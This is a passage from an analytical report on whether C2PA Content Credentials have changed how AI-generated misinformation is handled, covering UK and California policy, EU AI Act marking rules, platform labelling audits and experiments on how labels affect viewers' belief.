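The clearest government response came from the UK, which said on 6 October 2026 that it would test credentials on some of its digital content "over the next few weeks". The trial is short and comes almost three years after Ibrahim's testimony. In *Content Credentials*, Government Communications invites the public and journalists to check the content with Adobe's Inspect tool, and doesn't mention Truepic. It also slightly overpromises by telling readers they can verify that nobody has changed the content "in a misleading way", because a tool can detect a change but a person has to judge whether it misleads. In the United States,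 the Arizona Secretary of State had run a pilot by January 2025, though an image from it later failed validation.

California has come closest to what Truepic wanted, an end to the stripping of provenance data. From 1 January 2027, the state's AB 853, signed in October 2025, bars large online platforms from knowingly stripping this data and requires them to detect it and show it to users. The law doesn't name C2PA, but it refers to widely adopted specifications from an established standards body, which C2PA's supporters will presumably say describes their work.

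Results are harder to identify in research on labels. The standards institute NIST and the NSA both published reviews that covered C2PA, but reviewing the technology is different from funding experiments on how people understand the labels.

### The laws on AI-generated media

Other new laws deal mainly with the companies that make AI generators. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires them to mark synthetic images, audio, video and text in a form that machines can detect. The marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the starting date, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to give generators already on the market until February 2027. Article 50 doesn't mention C2PA. A voluntary code of practice is meant to supply the technical detail. Under its first draft, from December 2025, companies would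 combine several kinds of marking because no single one was sufficient. A company could use Content Credentials for part of this, but would probably need a watermark too.

California's SB 942, passed in 2024, requires developers of AI generators with more than a million monthly users to put a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio, and to offer a free tool that can detect it. The law doesn't mention C2PA. AB 853 postponed SB 942's start from 1 January to 2 August 2026 and extended it beyond developers. From 2027, sites that host AI models for download may not knowingly offer a generator that doesn't add the disclosures. This puts some pressure on developers of open-weight models, but users can still alter a model after downloading it.

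For devices first produced for sale in California from 2028, AB 853 requires phone and camera manufacturers to embed provenance information in photos by default, where this is technically feasible under a widely adopted standard. This goes further than Truepic wanted, since Ibrahim had asked only for an option. Samsung would have to start marking ordinary photos, and Apple's opt-in Reference mode might not be enough by itself.

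There is no good evidence that Truepic's testimony led to any of these laws. In November 2023, Ibrahim cited the EU's AI Act as a sign of where governments were already heading, and he was not addressing California's legislature. He also cited President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The laws seem to have helped the standard. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *The State of Content Authenticity in 2026* says regulation "undeniably accelerated" awareness and adoption during 2025, though it insists that the effort began long before. This account is fairly persuasive because the Initiative promotes the standard and has little reason to overstate lawmakers' role.

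## Whether provenance has changed how AI-generated misinformation is handled

Social media platforms label much more AI-generated media than they did in 2024, and Content Credentials probably explain part of the increase. But a label changes how misinformation is handled only if it helps viewers judge the media more accurately, reduces the spread of false media or leads someone to correct it sooner. The evidence on labelling is good, the evidence on viewers' judgement is mixed, and there is almost none on spread or correction.

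### What platforms do with credentials

TikTok reports the largest number of labelled items. In May 2024 it became the first social media company to agree to use Content Credentials to label AI-generated uploads automatically (Fortune, 2024). By July 2026 it had labelled more than 3 billion items as AI-generated, according to C2PA's announcement that TikTok was joining its steering committee (C2PA, 2026).

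C2PA says the 3 billion total includes items that TikTok identified through invisible watermarks and items that creators labelled themselves, as well as those identified through Content Credentials. Its announcement doesn't give a figure for each. More than 37 million creators had already used TikTok's own labels when TikTok began reading credentials, according to Tubefilter (2024). *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026) found that creators had applied 37% of the AI labels in a TikTok sample from August 2026. The 3 billion total also doesn't show how much AI media TikTok missed.

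Other platforms have made similar promises. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a review of platforms' published policies, lists nine that say they look for signals such as credentials, including Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn and YouTube. What the platforms do may differ from what they publish. Meta said in 2024 that it would use the standard to label AI images, though Instagram's rule that creators must disclose realistic AI media covers only video and audio. LinkedIn promised that year to label AI video. YouTube labels media from its own AI tools, reads C2PA metadata, and in May 2026 added a detection system that it doesn't describe in detail.

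X, then called Twitter, belonged to C2PA until Elon Musk bought the company. It now labels some AI media automatically, but in August 2026 it didn't disclose how, and it was the only one of the four platforms Rijsbosch and colleagues studied that didn't require creators to label their own AI media.

### Upload tests

The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) tested these promises. Reporters made a clip with Sora, OpenAI's video generator, confirmed that it carried Content Credentials, and posted it to eight platforms with the default settings. Only YouTube disclosed that the clip was synthetic, in a description that viewers had to click to open. All eight platforms stripped the credential. A single clip can't establish a labelling rate for any platform, but the result suggests that platforms normally stripped metadata in October 2025.

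Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, ran a much larger test that month. It published 516 posts containing AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, and the platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest did best, labelling 55%. Google and Meta regularly failed to label media made with their own generators.

In March 2026, Indicator repeated the test with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third, while Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images. Every platform except Instagram had improved since October. Results varied with the AI tool and the device used for the upload. LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything made with OpenAI's models, according to the IPTC. Meta, which sits on C2PA's steering committee,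 didn't seem to be attaching credentials to media from its meta.ai site.

In the most recent test, on 21 September 2026, Rijsbosch and colleagues uploaded 17 files from ten AI tools to four platforms. After 24 hours the platforms had labelled 36 of the 59 uploads (61%): 14 of 17 on Instagram, 10 of 17 on TikTok, 7 of 17 on X and 5 of 8 on YouTube. Instagram's labelling rate rose from 14% in March to 82%, but probably not all of that rise is improvement, because the two tests used different files and methods, and 17 uploads from one new account is a small sample.

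Six of the ten tools attached verifiable Content Credentials, and platforms labelled 28 of the 38 uploads from those tools (74%), against 8 of 21 from the other four (38%). The share was similar for the tools that attached credentials but did not use Google's SynthID watermark, at 15 of 21 (71%). These numbers are small, and the platforms may have read ordinary metadata in the same files, but the pattern is what one would expect if credentials make labelling more likely.

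X is probably an exception. It labelled every upload from its own AI tool, Grok, and from the three tools that use SynthID, but none from Adobe or CapCut, which attach credentials without SynthID. X may therefore rely on something other than credentials.

Rijsbosch and colleagues also downloaded posts and found that the platforms had stripped most of the original signals from the files, except those that Google's and OpenAI's own checking tools could still find. TikTok consistently attached a new credential recording its label, and some YouTube downloads had one too, an improvement on the Post's result a year earlier. A platform can read a credential, label the post and then discard the credential. Users of that platform see the label, but anyone who downloads the file and posts it elsewhere may pass on a copy with neither the label nor the credential.

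AI companies' public detection tools are an unreliable fallback. When Indicator looked at them in August 2026, seven providers didn't appear to have one, and only one company's tool recognised all the images from its own generator.

### Fakes already in circulation

Upload tests measure what happens to AI media when nobody tries to hide its origin. To study ordinary posts, Rijsbosch and colleagues collected 10,722 from Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube and examined 500 by hand. Among the 400 posts found by searching for risky subjects such as war, floods and Donald Trump, they identified 43 deepfakes (realistic synthetic media that could pass as genuine). Only 14 of the 43, or 33%, carried a platform's AI label. Posts found through AI-related keywords were labelled much more often, perhaps because people who openly describe a post as AI are also more willing to label it.

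These numbers are small and come from keyword searches, so they don't give a rate for a whole platform. The researchers also counted a post as synthetic only when they saw clear signs, so they probably missed the most convincing fakes. Still, the gap between 61% in the upload test and 33% here suggests that labelling works worst where deception is most likely. The deepfakes the researchers found had a median of 160,000 views.

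Some labels are also easy to miss. In the full collection, 40% of Instagram's labels and 18% of YouTube's appeared only in the post's description.

### Do labels improve people's judgement?

*Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions* (Feng, Ritchie and colleagues, 2023) reports an early experiment with mock credentials built to C2PA's design guidelines. In a feed resembling Twitter, 595 people in the US and UK rated nine images and videos, then rated them again with credentials they could open. For deceptive composites, which combine parts of different pictures, agreement with the false claim fell by 0.8 to 0.9 points on a five-point scale.

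Some participants also saw credentials marked "incomplete" or "invalid". On honest media, an incomplete credential lowered belief in the true claim by 0.45 points and an invalid one lowered it by 1.24. Participants seem to have taken a problem with the credential as a sign that something was wrong with the media itself, although an innocent edit can leave a history incomplete.

No group rated the feed twice without credentials, so rating it a second time may explain some of the change. It probably doesn't explain much, because belief in honest media barely moved in feeds where every credential was normal. The team included employees of two C2PA founders, Adobe and the BBC, who had little reason to exaggerate the harm.

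*Enabling ethical AI research through provenance disclosure* describes Truepic's work with the MIT Media Lab, in which the team used credentials to debrief participants and to make its deepfake videos traceable to MIT. It reports no test of whether the credentials changed anyone's judgement, so the work doesn't help to show whether provenance has changed how AI-generated misinformation is handled.

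Later experiments have mostly tested plain AI labels, which are what platforms usually show. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, surveyed 1,354 people using true and false claims, each with either an AI-generated or a human-made image. Labels reduced belief in false claims with AI images, but also made people more hesitant about true claims with labelled AI images and more likely to believe false claims with human-made images. The last effect is worrying because a real photograph with a false caption is an old and easy form of misinformation to which an AI label would not apply.

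Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, measured the effect on unlabelled images more directly. They showed six AI images and six real photographs to 877 German Instagram users in three groups, two of which saw labels on three of the AI images. On a scale from 0 to 1, an "AI-generated" label lowered belief that the event had happened by 0.091, while seeing labels raised belief in unlabelled images by 0.019.

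By a rough calculation from these two estimates, labelling a third of fakes, about the share labelled in the risky searches, would lower average belief across all fakes by only 0.018, a fifth of what complete labelling would achieve. Labelling less than about 17% would raise it. The calculation is probably too pessimistic, since the increase in belief for unlabelled AI images alone was 0.011 and not statistically significant. The increase was clearer for real photographs, where more belief is an improvement.

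The evidence is more encouraging for publishers who want to show that their pictures are real. Trattner, Forstner and colleagues tested credentials on news previews with 6,114 people in the US, UK and Norway (*C2PA Provenance Labels Increase Trust in News Platforms Across Western Countries*). A full credential, with details of the source and edits, raised trust in the news outlet by 0.50 points on a seven-point scale. A logo alone raised it by 0.13 points overall but had no effect in the US.

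But every picture in that experiment was a real stock or editorial image, and the researchers made up some credential details when they couldn't find them. The result shows that credentials increase trust, but not that they help people decide when trust is deserved. Less trusted outlets, such as The Sun, gained slightly more trust from credentials than highly trusted ones did.

### Has a credential settled a real dispute?

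In 2023 a fake image of an explosion near the Pentagon circulated as breaking news and caused a dip in the stock market. In 2026 fake group portraits linked Zohran Mamdani, New York's mayor, and other public figures to Jeffrey Epstein. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026) cites newsroom fact-checks for both cases. The Pentagon image appeared before platforms began reading credentials, so the Mamdani images are a fairer test of credentials. The documented correction in that case also came from journalists.

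Users also correct fakes. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite a study of X posts with Community Notes, which are corrections that users write and rate. About 11% of the notes mentioned AI generation, compared with 1% of the posts' captions.

None of these audits, experiments and fact-checks describes a credential settling a public dispute about an image. Such cases may exist, since a fact-checker could use a credential without emphasizing it. The closest example in Truepic's record is the report that Ukrainian prosecutors opened investigations using authenticated photos, but nobody has reported that the authentication was decisive.

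The best-documented change in moderation is a rule at YouTube. According to EMARKETER's *YouTube’s automatic AI labels test creator, advertiser trust*, creators can dispute an automatic AI label unless the file carries C2PA metadata confirming that AI generated all of it. This is sensible when the metadata is right, but it could also make a label based on misleading metadata harder to challenge. Microsoft, another of C2PA's founders, warns that someone who understands checking tools could subtly alter a real image so that the tools report it as AI-generated.

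Platforms also remove or demote synthetic media, which could affect its spread more than labelling does. Of the moderation decisions that Instagram reported under EU rules between January 2025 and September 2026, 9.31% concerned media tagged as synthetic, and nearly all of those were removals or demotions. The figures do not link these decisions to credentials. Rijsbosch and colleagues rechecked their 75 deepfakes, including those found through AI keywords, two to four weeks after collecting them. Four had disappeared, two with labels and two without, which is far too few to show whether labelling makes removal more likely.

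### How small losses add up

A credential can help a viewer only if several things go right in succession. Someone has to sign the file, the credential has to reach the platform, the platform has to show a label, the viewer has to notice it, and it has to change the viewer's mind. The share of viewings in which all this happens is

*p* = *s* × *d* × *l* × *n* × *j*,

where *s* is the share of fakes signed, *d* the share of those still signed on arrival, *l* the share of those labelled, *n* the share of labels noticed and *j* the share of noticed labels that change a judgement. The second term is close to what Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy synthetic visual media*, call durability, the probability that a signal survives the changes a file goes through on its way to viewers.

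Take 1,000 occasions on which somebody sees an AI fake. The shares here are illustrative, and only the labelling rate is close to a measured one:

- AI tools signed 60% of the fakes, which leaves 600 viewings.
- The credential reached the platform in 70% of those, which leaves 420.
- The platform labelled 75% of those, which leaves 315.
- The viewer noticed half of the labels, which leaves about 158.
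- The label changed the viewer's judgement in 30% of those, which leaves about 47.

Provenance changes a judgement in just under 5% of viewings, although no single step looks disastrous. If platforms labelled every signed file that reached them, the number would rise from 47 to 63 per 1,000 viewings. If every file were signed, kept its provenance data and was labelled, it would reach 150, and the remaining losses would depend on label design and on viewers.

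The shares also vary with who made the fake. Someone who wants to deceive people can strip the credential before posting. If only 10% of credentials survived that, the total would fall to about 7 in 1,000. Visible marks can also be removed. OpenAI put both a credential and a logo on Sora videos, but tutorials on removing the logo appeared within a week of the app's release, according to Axios' *Spot a Sora fake, while you still can* (2025).

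The calculation leaves out anything a platform does without showing a label. Andy Parsons of Adobe told Indicator that platforms sometimes read C2PA data for internal purposes without displaying it. If they use it to limit the spread of fakes, credentials could be helping more than outsiders can measure.

### Is it too early to judge?

Supporters of the standard say that adoption is too recent to judge. A Google spokesperson told the Post in October 2025 that it "will take time", and Parsons predicted that month that platforms would soon display more credentials. Platforms have since moved in that direction, with four of the five in Indicator's audit improving by March. The September test came only seven weeks after the EU began requiring AI developers to mark their output. The 2025 results therefore do not establish the standard's limit.

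Time should help with inconsistent signing and labelling. It will do much less about people who remove credentials on purpose.

The other defence is that verifying real images matters more than catching fakes. Truepic has argued on its blog for more transparency about authentic media, and it took part in the first large-scale attempt to provide it. In October 2024 YouTube introduced a "Captured with a camera" label, and the first video to carry it came from Truepic, according to PetaPixel's *YouTube’s New Content Credentials Point Toward a More Transparent Future* (2024). Creators needed "a careful workflow" to keep the credential intact, and YouTube put the information in the expanded description, where few viewers were likely to see it.

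Attaching credentials to real photos is the stronger defence, because an honest photographer wants to keep the credential and a forger doesn't. Trattner and colleagues' results also suggest that viewers respond to detailed credentials on real pictures. But none of the four upload tests included a signed camera photo, so they don't show how often platforms display such credentials. Removing credentials is also a bigger problem for real photos. A platform can discard a credential after using it to add an AI label, but a viewer who wants to verify a real photo needs the credential itself or has to trust the platform's summary.

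Credentials on real images are therefore more likely to be useful outside social media for now. A news organisation can show them on its own website, and a photographer whose picture is disputed can send a fact-checker or a court the original file with its credential intact.
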